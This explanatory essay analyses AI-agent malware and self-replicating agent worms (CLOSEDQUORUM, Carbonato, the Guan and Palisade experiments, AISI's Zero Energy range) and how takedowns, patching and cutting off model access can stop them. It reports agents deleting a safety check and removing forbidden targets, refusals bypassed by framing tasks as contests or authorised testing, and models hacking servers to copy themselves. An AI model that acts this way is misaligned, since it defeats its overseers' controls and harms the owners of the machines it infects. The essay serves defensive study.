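CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that the security group Cisco Talos described in September 2026, comes closest to malware that needs no orders. As Fetterman explains in *The Closed Quorum* (2026), it has no dedicated command server. It queries up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) for its next action, counts their answers as votes and carries out the winning option. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

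The models choose from a short menu of actions. According to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), these include stealing data, hiding code inside another program and keeping the malware on the machine. The "move" option had no working code in the copy that Talos analysed. If the models' answers are tied, the program follows DeepSeek's. Using several models helps the program reach a decision even when one refuses to answer.

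Talos has no confirmation that anyone has deployed CLOSEDQUORUM. The publicly distributed copy has placeholders instead of keys to the model accounts, so Talos did not observe a complete run and worked out the voting procedure from the code. We therefore know that somebody designed malware to work this way, but not whether it succeeds against real victims.

The design is also only partly new. Worms spread without orders long before language models existed, and an ordinary program could work through such a short menu in a fixed sequence. The models can add some judgement about which action suits a particular machine, but they can only choose from the menu the programmer wrote.

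CLOSEDQUORUM can be idle too, since it sleeps and tries again if none of the models gives a usable answer. It depends on model providers instead of an operator, and the providers may be easier to cut off. Fetterman told Decipher that refusals, usage limits and garbled answers give defenders opportunities.

### Botnets that still wait for a person

Other AI-assisted botnets that researchers described in 2026 relied more on their operators. ToxNetV2 is a peer-to-peer botnet for Linux machines in which only the controller uses a model. According to Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, the controller sends the model information about the botnet and turns the model's recommendations into a list of proposed actions. It carries out some minor actions, such as keeping logs, without approval. It carries out the rest only after the operator types a command that approves the whole list.

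Approving everything with one command is a weak check on the model, but it is enough for a takedown to work, because the serious proposals would stay pending without the operator. The ordinary bots have no model to consult, so defenders can treat them much as they treated the bots of Storm or Zeus.

Carbonato puts an agent on every machine it infects. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes how it breaks into servers whose owners have left Docker, a tool for running software in isolated containers, open to the internet without a password. Carbonato then installs Hermes Agent, an ordinary open-source agent, and adds a 39-line file of instructions to carry out tasks sent through the messaging app Telegram, stay on the machine and collect login credentials.

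*Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an agent that waits for a task, then uses a model to write the commands to carry it out. Closing the operators' Telegram accounts would probably stop most of this activity. However, the agent also has a standing instruction to collect credentials, which it could follow without new orders if something else started the model. The Carbonato botnet would still spread, because it scans neighbouring networks for new victims every five minutes. It also opens a separate remote connection to each machine, which defenders would have to cut as well.

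Arghire (2026), in *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining*, reports a more limited use of a model. The x47.c botnet uses xAI's Grok only to choose among predefined actions for keeping the malware on an infected machine.

Two cases that security companies reported in July 2026, both described by The Hacker News, are better evidence than CLOSEDQUORUM that agents can attack without step-by-step orders. In one, Hermes Agent, running on a DeepSeek model, looked for targets and launched attacks without human intervention. In the other, attackers left Hermes Agent to work unattended against Thailand's Ministry of Finance and breached several systems. The Hacker News does not describe either as a botnet, though. If an attacker runs such an agent on a single server, police can stop it by seizing that server.

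### Rebuilding a command server in minutes

Agents can also weaken a takedown by making a lost server easy to replace. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, by TrendAI, the research arm of the security company Trend Micro, examines 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal. In March and April 2026, the criminal used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to run a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic. He or she typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and the agent did the technical work. The agent wrote 89% of the text in the logs.

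On 23 March, after firewalls and antivirus programs had begun blocking the bots' old route to the server, the criminal told the agent to study a guide to moving the server. A new server was running six minutes later. The agent eventually found that traffic was going to both the old and new servers, and asked the criminal to shut down the old one. Reconnecting all the bots took two hours and forty minutes from the first instruction, including a break the criminal took.

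Everything the agent needed to rebuild the server was in three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes. They were a statement to the model that it was working for an authorised security tester, a manual for running the botnet, and instructions for restoring it on a new machine. TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but "lose impact when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders can respond".

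That conclusion is fair for seizing servers, but less so for seizing domain names. A new server is useless unless the bots can find it. The mix-up between the two servers suggests that both used the same domain name, which the criminal still controlled. If defenders had taken control of that name and any others in the bots' code, the agent could still have rebuilt the server, but the criminal would have had to reinfect the clinic's computers or find another way in to regain control of them.

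The bots were simple scripts that requested a command from the server every five seconds, so cutting them off would have left them idle. The agent did not help the botnet to grow by itself either. The model refused to write a program that would spread across a network and infect as many machines as possible, even though the criminal had got around its safeguards for other work.

### Losing the count of infected machines

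A sinkhole cuts off the operator and also gives defenders a list of victims, because few uninfected machines would contact it. Rossow and colleagues generally preferred sinkholing to breaking a botnet into disconnected pieces, partly because a sinkhole's logs record which machines are infected and when each was last active. After the Gameover Zeus operation, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, sent network operators free nightly reports of the infected machines on their networks.

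Other ways of counting can miss most of the bots. Rossow and colleagues asked bots in the larger of two Sality networks for their peer lists and found 22,351 addresses in a day. When they instead ran a machine that posed as a bot and waited for others to contact it, they found 912,090.

Consulting a commercial model doesn't expose an agent in this way, because thousands of legitimate programs contact the same services. Decipher reports that Talos recommends detecting CLOSEDQUORUM by watching for unusual combinations of behaviour. Few legitimate programs contact several competing model providers and also read the part of Windows' memory that holds login details.

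This approach can find infections on monitored computers, such as those at many companies. It won't count infections on unmonitored home machines, the kind Mirai infected. The scans described earlier don't provide that count either, because they count exposed OpenClaw panels, not hijacked agents.

Defenders can still count some hijacked agents when the criminals need something back from the agents. Stolen passwords, for example, have to go somewhere, and whoever seizes that destination gets a partial list of victims. If agents regularly visit an outsider's web page for instructions, defenders can also count them by taking over the page and logging its visitors, though they would still have to separate the agents from people and search engines.

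### Bots that install whatever the server offers

Defenders have sometimes used a botnet's own command system to remove it. Emotet was malware that spread through spam and then installed other criminals' malware. In January 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, police outside the United States replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file of their own. The bots downloaded the file during a routine update, and it cut them off from their operators. The servers also held about 1.6 million internet addresses that appeared to belong to infected computers.

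The police had also arranged for Emotet to remove itself. In January they sent out a file that deleted the entries that kept Emotet running at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's clock. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office led this part of the operation, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The three-month wait gave investigators time to collect evidence and identify infected systems, and gave users time to clean them up. By then, the office had redirected more than 50,000 systems to police servers. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

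The police update worked because the bots followed their update routine without judging what the update was for. Rossow and colleagues had similarly suggested years earlier that police who captured the equipment operators used to create signed orders could tell the bots to clean up after themselves.

An agent may be less obedient if the order arrives as a message. Carbonato's agents, for example, have instructions both to do what the operator asks and to stay on the machine. If police took over the operators' account and told the agents to delete themselves, the two instructions would conflict, and the model might follow either. It might also refuse for some other reason, or misunderstand the message.

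An agent is a model inside ordinary software, and that software can't evaluate an update any more than Emotet could. If the software automatically installs updates from a server that defenders control, the defenders can replace or remove the whole program without passing the command through the model. Uninstallers should therefore target the software around the model.

This approach could still fail if an agent with full control of a machine had already changed its own update settings, for instance because an earlier update had interrupted its task. It could also fail if the agent had copied itself elsewhere. The police could keep Emotet's uninstaller very simple because they knew which entries the malware used to start itself. An uninstaller written for one installation of an agent could miss a copy that the agent had set up differently.

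### How a takedown of agents would differ

Seizing a server or domain name is still worthwhile when an outsider sends agents their orders, as with many hijacked agents and those that criminals deploy themselves. It stops new orders and may reveal who the victims are. It does little to stop an owner-tasked agent that is causing damage, because its instructions come from its owner. A self-directed agent might have no outside source of orders.

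The Gameover Zeus operation is a better model for dealing with agents than the seizure of a single server, because investigators closed every known channel at once. Speed matters even more when an agent can rebuild a server within minutes. Defenders would want to simultaneously seize the domain names, messaging accounts and places where stolen data arrives, so that neither the operator nor the agents could use a surviving channel to replace a lost one.

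Defenders would need a different way to tell whether a takedown had worked. Investigators could regard a Gameover Zeus bot as contained once it was communicating only with the sinkhole. An agent might contact the sinkhole, get no answer and continue with its last instruction, so defenders would have to keep monitoring the machine's activity until someone removed the agent.

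## Does patching a flaw still stop the spread?

Patching protects machines that malware has yet to reach, whereas a takedown deals with those it already controls. A patch is an update that removes a flaw from a program, so a worm that relies on the flaw can't enter a patched machine. This defence depends on bots running fixed code that tries the same attack on every machine.

### One patch against WannaCry

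WannaCry was a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, spreading through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. In England it infected 34 National Health Service (NHS) trusts and about 600 other NHS organisations, mostly doctors' practices. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the disruption led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

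Every infected NHS organisation had Windows computers that lacked the patch for this flaw or ran versions Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released the patch in March. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had told trusts to install it.

NHS security was poor in other ways too. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Yet this one patch would have protected the Windows 7 machines from WannaCry, because the worm could not find another weakness when its usual attack failed. Changing a camera's factory password similarly protected it from Mirai.

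WannaCry's unchanging code also contained a kill switch linked to a web domain. A security researcher activated it on the first evening, and the worm stopped locking devices.

### A worm that devises its attack on arrival

An AI agent can work out how to attack a machine after reaching it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built to do this. It uses an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU).

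The agent examines a machine, guesses at its weaknesses and tries an attack suited to that machine. If the attack fails, the agent uses the result to revise its guess. After enough failures it moves on, and another copy may try the same machine later. Once an agent gains administrator access, it installs a copy of itself, which looks for further targets.

Small models make many mistakes at this kind of work, so Guan and colleagues wrote software to support them. The software splits the job into stages, records what the agent has found, supplies notes on relevant types of flaw and makes the agent abandon approaches that keep failing. It also includes ready-made tools for installing copies. The researchers think earlier tests underrated small models because they gave them much less help.

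The researchers released the worm on an isolated network modeled on a company's. The network had 33 virtual machines. Twenty-five ran Linux, and five of those stood in for machines with GPUs. Four ran Windows, and the other four imitated a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. Each of the 15 runs began with one agent and lasted seven days without human help.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chains had seven generations of copies. The 23.1 machines make up 70% of the network. The paper gives this share as 73.8%, but that figure is the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

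Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up public information about these flaws in a store of documents, and it took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. An attacker can therefore equip such a worm to exploit a new flaw by adding a document, without retraining the model.

A weak device such as a printer can't run a language model, so a copy of the worm there sends its queries to copies on machines with GPUs. Guan and colleagues conclude that removing any single machine would not stop the worm. Their main runs did not test this, because the GPUs were outside the network and every copy's queries went back through the machine where the run started. In a separate test, agents that already had administrator access to a GPU machine got the model and a new copy of the worm running there in 22 of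 32 attempts.

### How far one patch would have helped

The planted weaknesses differed from machine to machine. Patching one might have kept the worm off that machine, and off a few others if passwords stored there would have let it into them, but most of the network would have remained vulnerable.

Installing every available patch would still have left 18 of the 33 machines exposed. The planted route on each of these used no catalogued software flaw, only things like weak passwords, careless settings and errors in custom applications, which ordinary updates don't fix. On the other 15, the route to full control included at least one catalogued flaw, so patching would have broken it.

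The worm's flexibility came with mistakes and delays. It succeeded in only 8 of 30 attempts on a machine with the Windows flaw that WannaCry used. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Mirai, which used a fixed list of passwords, had spread far faster.

Individual attempts often failed, but the worm still took over most of the network because its copies kept trying. Guan and colleagues give a success rate of 44% for exploitation, while their machine-by-machine results add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about a third. Success rates ranged from 15 in 15 on one machine to 1 in 54 on another. In two thirds of the failures, the agent found the right weakness and chose a suitable technique but made a mistake carrying it out. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

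However, nobody was defending the network. The machines had no antivirus, active firewall or endpoint detection (software that watches a computer for suspicious activity). Each had at least one planted weakness, and every machine could reach every other. In a real company, the worm would have to find the weak machines among better-protected ones, perhaps while someone monitored the network.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. That seems right, since Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

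### Models told to copy themselves

In Guan and colleagues' main runs, the worm didn't have to set up a model on the machines it captured. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested agents on the whole process, from breaking into a server to starting a working copy of a model there. They work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities.

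Each agent received a prompt to break into a particular server, obtain login details and install a copy of a model and its agent software, then worked without human help. The researchers counted a run as successful if the copied model answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT are hosted and have no access to their own files, so they copied a Qwen model.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
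|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
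| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The older Claude models were better at breaking into a server than at producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. In most of the other runs, it failed to transfer the model's files. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, had mostly overcome this problem.

Some of the percentages look high because they exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it cooperated, but in only 15% of all its runs. Refusals are a weak defence, however, because Air and colleagues found that presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could get around them.

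The researchers also tested whether a copy could spread further. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one prompt, and it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which they stopped the experiment. Each server had a different flaw, so a patch for the first would not have protected the next. This chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not how often it would work. In separate step-by-step tests with the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19% on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

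All these agents were following instructions to hack and to copy themselves, and Guan and colleagues had also built their worm to spread. The experiments therefore show what an operator could do with such agents, not whether an agent would spread without being told to. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

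The servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software and login details stored where the agent could find them. The prompt named the server, which had a GPU powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to an agent spreading on the real internet is probably finding such servers with flaws that current open-weight models can exploit.

### A harder test

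AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a network with better protection than those in the two experiments. Zero Energy imitates a research company's network and has no deliberately planted route to full control. The two OpenAI models in the title took it over in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, failed every time.

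GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes models that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This behavior makes it harder to dismiss Guan and colleagues' results as due only to easy targets.

But AISI had made the test easier in several ways. It switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network's patches predated September 2026. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to incidents. Zorz also reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without breaking into the machines on the network's edge. The models had to obtain one administrator's password data rather than install copies of themselves, so nobody has yet shown a worm spreading through a network like this.

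### From test networks to home networks

None of these tests imitated a home. The closest evidence comes from the four small devices on Guan and colleagues' network, where the worm took control in 50 of 91 attempts. The imitation printer still had its factory password, the weakness that Mirai exploited. But all four devices were virtual machines running a compact version of Linux. A real camera may have too little memory or storage for the worm's software, and the worm already had trouble installing itself on minimal systems.

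The worm also started inside the company's network. A home router normally blocks connections that begin outside, so the worm would first need an exposed device or an infected computer to get in. There may be many such entry points, judging by Mirai's spread and the scans for exposed OpenClaw installations.

Once the worm was inside, a typical home would look more like the test network. Its devices usually share one network, their owners often install updates late, and nobody is watching for an attack. But there are fewer devices to capture, and few homes have a computer that could run the model Guan and colleagues used. In most infected homes, the worm would therefore depend on a model running somewhere else.

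An agent inside a badly maintained home network could plausibly get into several devices, and no single patch would protect them all. We can't estimate from these experiments how many homes it would reach, because none of them tested how often an agent gets past the router.

### Defences that depend on knowing the attack

Antivirus programs traditionally compare files with samples of known malware. This works less well when an agent writes new attack code for each machine, because defenders have no earlier sample to compare it with.

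Malware matching can still help, because each copy of Guan and colleagues' worm carried the same supporting software. A defender who had captured one copy could search for others, at least until an agent changed its software. Agents did so several times, with some removing machines from a list of forbidden targets and others deleting a safety check that had wrongly prevented new copies from starting. WannaCry could not have removed its own kill switch like this. The researchers still contained the worm, because their main controls ran outside the virtual machines, where its agents couldn't reach them.

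In Air and colleagues' study, agents also chose different transfer methods and set up the model in different folders with different startup scripts. The model's own files were the same each time, but finding them proves little, because many people run Qwen models legitimately.

Patching loses less of its value, because each patch still removes a route and much real crime depends on old routes. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that in November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

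However, owners now have less time to install patches. NHS trusts had eight weeks between NHS Digital's first alert and WannaCry. Attackers exploited one of the three recent flaws in Guan and colleagues' study within 10 hours of its disclosure. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised IT teams to patch within hours and expose less to the internet. Few people at home will patch that quickly by hand, so automatic updates are the only realistic option.

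### Defences that work against unfamiliar attacks

Network separation limits which machines an infected one can contact, whatever flaw the attacker uses. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls facing the internet would have protected even unpatched NHS organisations from infection in 2017. Trusts could also have isolated devices running Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched, although staff might then have had to do some work by hand.

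Network separation reduces the number of machines on which an agent can improvise. Guan and colleagues call their network, which has no internal barriers, a worst case. At home, an owner could put cameras and an OpenClaw machine on a guest network so that neither can reach the family's laptops. But someone has to configure the barriers correctly, as the router mistake in Zero Energy shows.

Limiting permissions matters because an agent with a valid password can get in without exploiting a flaw. On five of the 33 machines in Guan and colleagues' network, the planted way in was a password that also appeared elsewhere. In one run, which was excluded from the main results, the researchers accidentally packaged administrator passwords with the worm. An agent found them and shared them with the other copies, and the worm spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped all but one of the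 agents, which they had missed. That agent still had the passwords and spread through the network again. Patching would not have prevented this second outbreak, but changing the passwords during the cleanup probably would have slowed it considerably.

Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour without knowing the exploit behind it. Guan and colleagues' worm repeatedly used unusual network ports, added new login keys and tried the same passwords on several machines. Air and colleagues list other signs, including large file transfers, network scanning and unexpected use of a GPU. These signs would be less reliable against an agent whose operator had told it to hide, and some also appear in legitimate AI work.

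Detection has to be fast enough to stop the spread. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, and the researchers cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Guan and colleagues' slower worm reached half its network in five days. Companies would need systems that isolate a suspicious machine before a person investigates. On a home network, where nobody reads security alerts, the router or the internet provider would have to isolate the machine.

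## What does an agent need to keep running, and who can cut it off?

Defenders can also stop an agent by taking away its language model, which a bot doesn't need. The software around an agent calls a model for every decision, so without one the agent can't choose its next step. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, working with Germany and Canada, acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices in total, mostly cameras, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. As with Mirai, the devices' owners paid the running costs, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about Amodei's warning.

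Rob T. Lee's leash argument, which Sabin reported, starts from this difference. A swarm of agents needs models and computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor its activity and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, no provider can do that, but the attackers have to pay for the computing power. Lee concluded that defenders have leverage over the swarm either way.

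The weak point is the assumption that attackers pay for the hardware that runs their models. Botnet operators made money by using other people's hardware, and they could try to do the same with models.

### When a provider runs the model

An agent on a hosted model sends the model provider its task, history and tool results with each call. The model provider can therefore see much more than an internet service provider, which sees only that traffic is passing. The model provider can suspend the account, so that the agent's next call will fail, or change or withdraw the model for everyone.

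Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* describes how two of Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026. Fable 5 also had a milder control, in which Anthropic's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model.

Withdrawing one model does little to stop an agent if another model can do the same work. Security leaders wrote in a letter, reported in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could replicate the capability at issue. They had a reason to stress this because they were defending the banned model, but an attacker can make the same comparison.

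Suspending accounts is much more common. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant's account but acknowledges that this did not stop the system, which ran on the service's own premises with local models. In another case, a group in Yemen that had used Claude to develop rocket guidance software lost its accounts, but it had already built simulation tools that worked offline.

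Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that the company had seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans became too much trouble. He gave no figures for how many did so or how well the replacements worked.

These cases only partly test whether a model provider can stop an agent by cutting off access. In Mali and Yemen, Claude helped to write software that could later run without it, so a ban could only stop further development. An agent that depends on Claude for each step would stop at its next call after a ban, unless its software could switch to another model. CLOSEDQUORUM was designed to query four models, so a ban by one provider would not disable it.

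### How much memory an open-weight model needs

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and a computer needs to hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters, about as many as the smaller Qwen models in Air and colleagues' experiments, and somebody has compressed each parameter to 4 bits:

30 billion × 4 bits = 120 billion bits = 15 billion bytes = 15 GB

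The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text it is using. A model with 48 layers that stores 1,024 two-byte numbers per layer needs about 0.1 MB for each token. If an agent's instructions, notes and command output come to 30,000 tokens, that adds about 3 GB, for a total of 18 GB. A home camera usually has well under 1 GB.

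Larger models need data-centre hardware. The largest Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested has 122 billion parameters. Its files took up about 119 GB, and it ran on two H100 GPUs.

A camera can still take part if a bigger machine runs the model for it, as in Guan and colleagues' design. If an operator controls 10,000 machines and 3% of them can hold the 30-billion-parameter model, those 300 machines would have to run it for the other 9,700, or about 32 each.

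The 3% is an assumption, since nobody has surveyed the graphics cards of hacked machines. The nearest figures come from Valve's monthly survey of users of Steam, its games store. In July 2026, 25.9% of those surveyed had a graphics card with 16 GB of memory and 5.43% had one with 24 GB, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*. At least 31% therefore had a card that could hold the compressed parameters, but a 16 GB card would not have enough room left for the 3 GB of working memory. On those cards, the agent would have to use much shorter texts or move part of the model to the computer's slower main memory.

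The computers in Steam's survey are far from typical of a botnet. The survey combines Windows, Linux and Mac computers, as Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* notes, and leaves out the cameras and routers that make up most of a botnet like Mirai. If one hacked machine in ten were a gaming computer like those in the survey, about 3% of all hacked machines would have at least 16 GB of GPU memory, which happens to match the assumption, and only about 0.5% would have a 24 GB card.

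| Assumption about the 10,000 machines | Machines that can run the model | Other machines per host |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten is a gaming computer, and the model needs a 24 GB card | 54 | 184 |
| 3% can hold the model | 300 | 32 |
| Same share of GPU machines as on Guan and colleagues' test network (5 in 33) | 1,515 | 6 |
| All are gaming computers, and a 16 GB card is enough | 3,133 | 2 |

A shortage of hosts would slow the agents down. Suppose each of the 300 hosts handles one request at a time and takes 10 seconds to answer. With about 33 agents sharing each host, including the host's own agent, each agent would get an answer every five and a half minutes. An attack needing 300 requests would take more than a day. Hosts can process several requests together, so the real delay might be much shorter, but gaming computers are also switched off for much of the day, which would lengthen it.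 Their owners are also more likely than a camera's owner to notice the intrusion, because a graphics card running at full load is hot and noisy and makes games slow.

Air and colleagues point out that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs today. They expect that to change as capable models shrink and more people install GPUs.

### Models that belong to somebody else

Attackers don't have to install a model if they can find one already running. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a tool that searches for models anyone on the internet can reach and uses them to plan break-ins. In the summer of 2026, the tool sent its full instructions to a honeypot, a decoy that the security company Symantec ran to imitate an unprotected AI service. The instructions told the model to scan for targets, steal databases and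 passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The model's owner would pay for the computing, while the attackers would stay anonymous and avoid a provider's bans.

The decoy did not carry out any of the instructions, so they are evidence of what the operators wanted, not of how well the tool worked. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model only did the planning, while the tool's own modules did the scanning, break-ins and mining on other victims' machines. With this design, a few hijacked models could direct many devices too weak to run one. A second request to the decoy contained a mining script that appears to have been written for camera servers.

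An agent would have many models to borrow. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found 175,000 exposed machines running open-weight models through Ollama, which runs such models on a user's own hardware. Nearly half were set up to let the model use tools. About 32% were on telecom and home networks, according to Red Sky Alliance's republication of the research.

The total overstates what an attacker could use at any one time, because it covers 293 days of scanning. A core of 23,000 machines produced most of the activity, and some of those may run models too small to plan an attack. But 23,000 is still far more than the 300 hosts in the example above, which weakens the claim that attackers using open-weight models must pay for their computing. In research quoted by SecurityWeek, SentinelOne wrote, "The victim pays the electricity bill and infrastructure costs".

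Stolen accounts offer the same advantage with better models. A program normally identifies itself to a model provider with an API key, a string of characters tied to a paying account. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell the key, use computing at someone else's expense, and make an attack look like the work of the rightful owner.

A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with real customers' requests. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A third attacker broke into an AI company's testing system, and its operation automatically switched from its own keys to the victim's.

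The provider or the owner can cancel a stolen key immediately, but only once someone notices the theft. If that takes three weeks, a worm like Guan and colleagues' would have ample time to spread.

### Owners who pay willingly

Nobody has to steal computing for an agent that people install themselves, such as OpenClaw, because its owner pays the model provider and wants the service to continue. The provider sees an ordinary customer. If an outsider hijacks the agent and uses it sparingly, the extra cost may be too small for the owner to notice on the bill.

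The provider can still suspend the account if it recognises the attack, but this also ends the agent's useful work, whereas a camera's owner loses nothing when defenders disable a bot on it. The provider is likely to want stronger evidence than it would need against an anonymous new account, because an owner whose agent answers customers or keeps a website online would have good reason to complain about a mistaken suspension.

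Owners can also cut off an agent by setting a spending limit. A hijacked agent that makes thousands of extra calls would reach the limit and stop, even if neither the owner nor the provider had understood what it was doing. The provider must enforce the limit, because an agent with full control of the owner's machine could change a setting stored there. A spending limit doesn't help if the owner runs an open-weight model on a home GPU, where the only running cost is electricity.

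### Smaller models and cheaper computing

Air and colleagues' results suggest that the hardware requirement can fall quickly. The largest Qwen model ran on two H100 GPUs, which together cost $5–8 an hour to rent. The newer Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more often and ran on a single A100, at $1–2 an hour. At 4 bits per parameter, its 27 billion parameters would take up 13.5 GB.

Air and colleagues argue that self-copying models can therefore run on consumer hardware. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which says a top consumer graphics card can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. That is plausible, but they ran the model on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Heavy compression can make a model less accurate, and their tests don't show how often a compressed copy on a gaming card would succeed.

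Graphics cards are not getting cheaper, and TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* forecasts further price rises. Rising prices slow the spread of suitable home machines, but they do not affect an attacker who hijacks a card somebody has already bought.

Whether the cost deters attackers depends on what they hope to earn. Anthropic reports that one attacker sought $1.5–2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim, while renting one A100 for a 30-day month costs only about $720–1,440. Renting 300 would cost $216,000–432,000 a month. An operator would probably need fewer, since an A100 can do more than a gaming card, but it would still be hard to recover the cost from thousands of cameras that each earn very little. Lee's argument therefore applies more strongly to a large population in which every device has an agent than to a few agents attacking rich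 companies.

### How losing a model compares with losing a command server

| What defenders cut off | Who can do it | What stops | What can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A botnet's command server | Police or a domain registry, often with a court order | New orders to the bots | A backup channel |
| An account or API key | The model provider, or the key's rightful owner | Every agent using that account or key | Another account, a stolen key or an open-weight model |
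| A hosted model | The provider, sometimes on a government's orders | Every agent that uses the model, including harmless ones | Another model of similar ability |
| An exposed open-weight model | The machine's owner or internet provider | Agents that borrow it | Another exposed model |
| A hacked machine running a model | The machine's owner or internet provider | Agents that depend on it | Another hacked host |
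| A rented GPU server | The rental company | Agents that depend on it | Another rental company |

Cutting off an agent's access to its model can stop it, even if it would keep working after its operator disappeared. This works whether the agent serves its owner, an outsider or nobody, so defenders don't need to find out which.

Programs that an agent has already started could keep running after the agent loses access to its model. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. Jobs like these are ordinary programs that could run without the model, so defenders would still have to clean the machine.

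The dependence on a model also gives defenders a new way to gather evidence. A sinkhole shows which bots are connecting to it, but usually little about what the operator planned. To get an answer from Symantec's decoy, the tool had to send its goals, its rules and definitions of about 74 tools. The decoy was a poor way to count infections, because most of the more than 127,000 requests it logged, from tens of thousands of addresses, were scans for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for configuration files.

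A population of agents that uses one provider resembles a botnet with one command server, except that the provider is a known company that can act under its terms of service. A population that runs its own open-weight models is closer to a peer-to-peer botnet. Each of Air and colleagues' copies could run without outside help once it had the model's files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a widely distributed worm might survive the removal of its original attacker or first model service.

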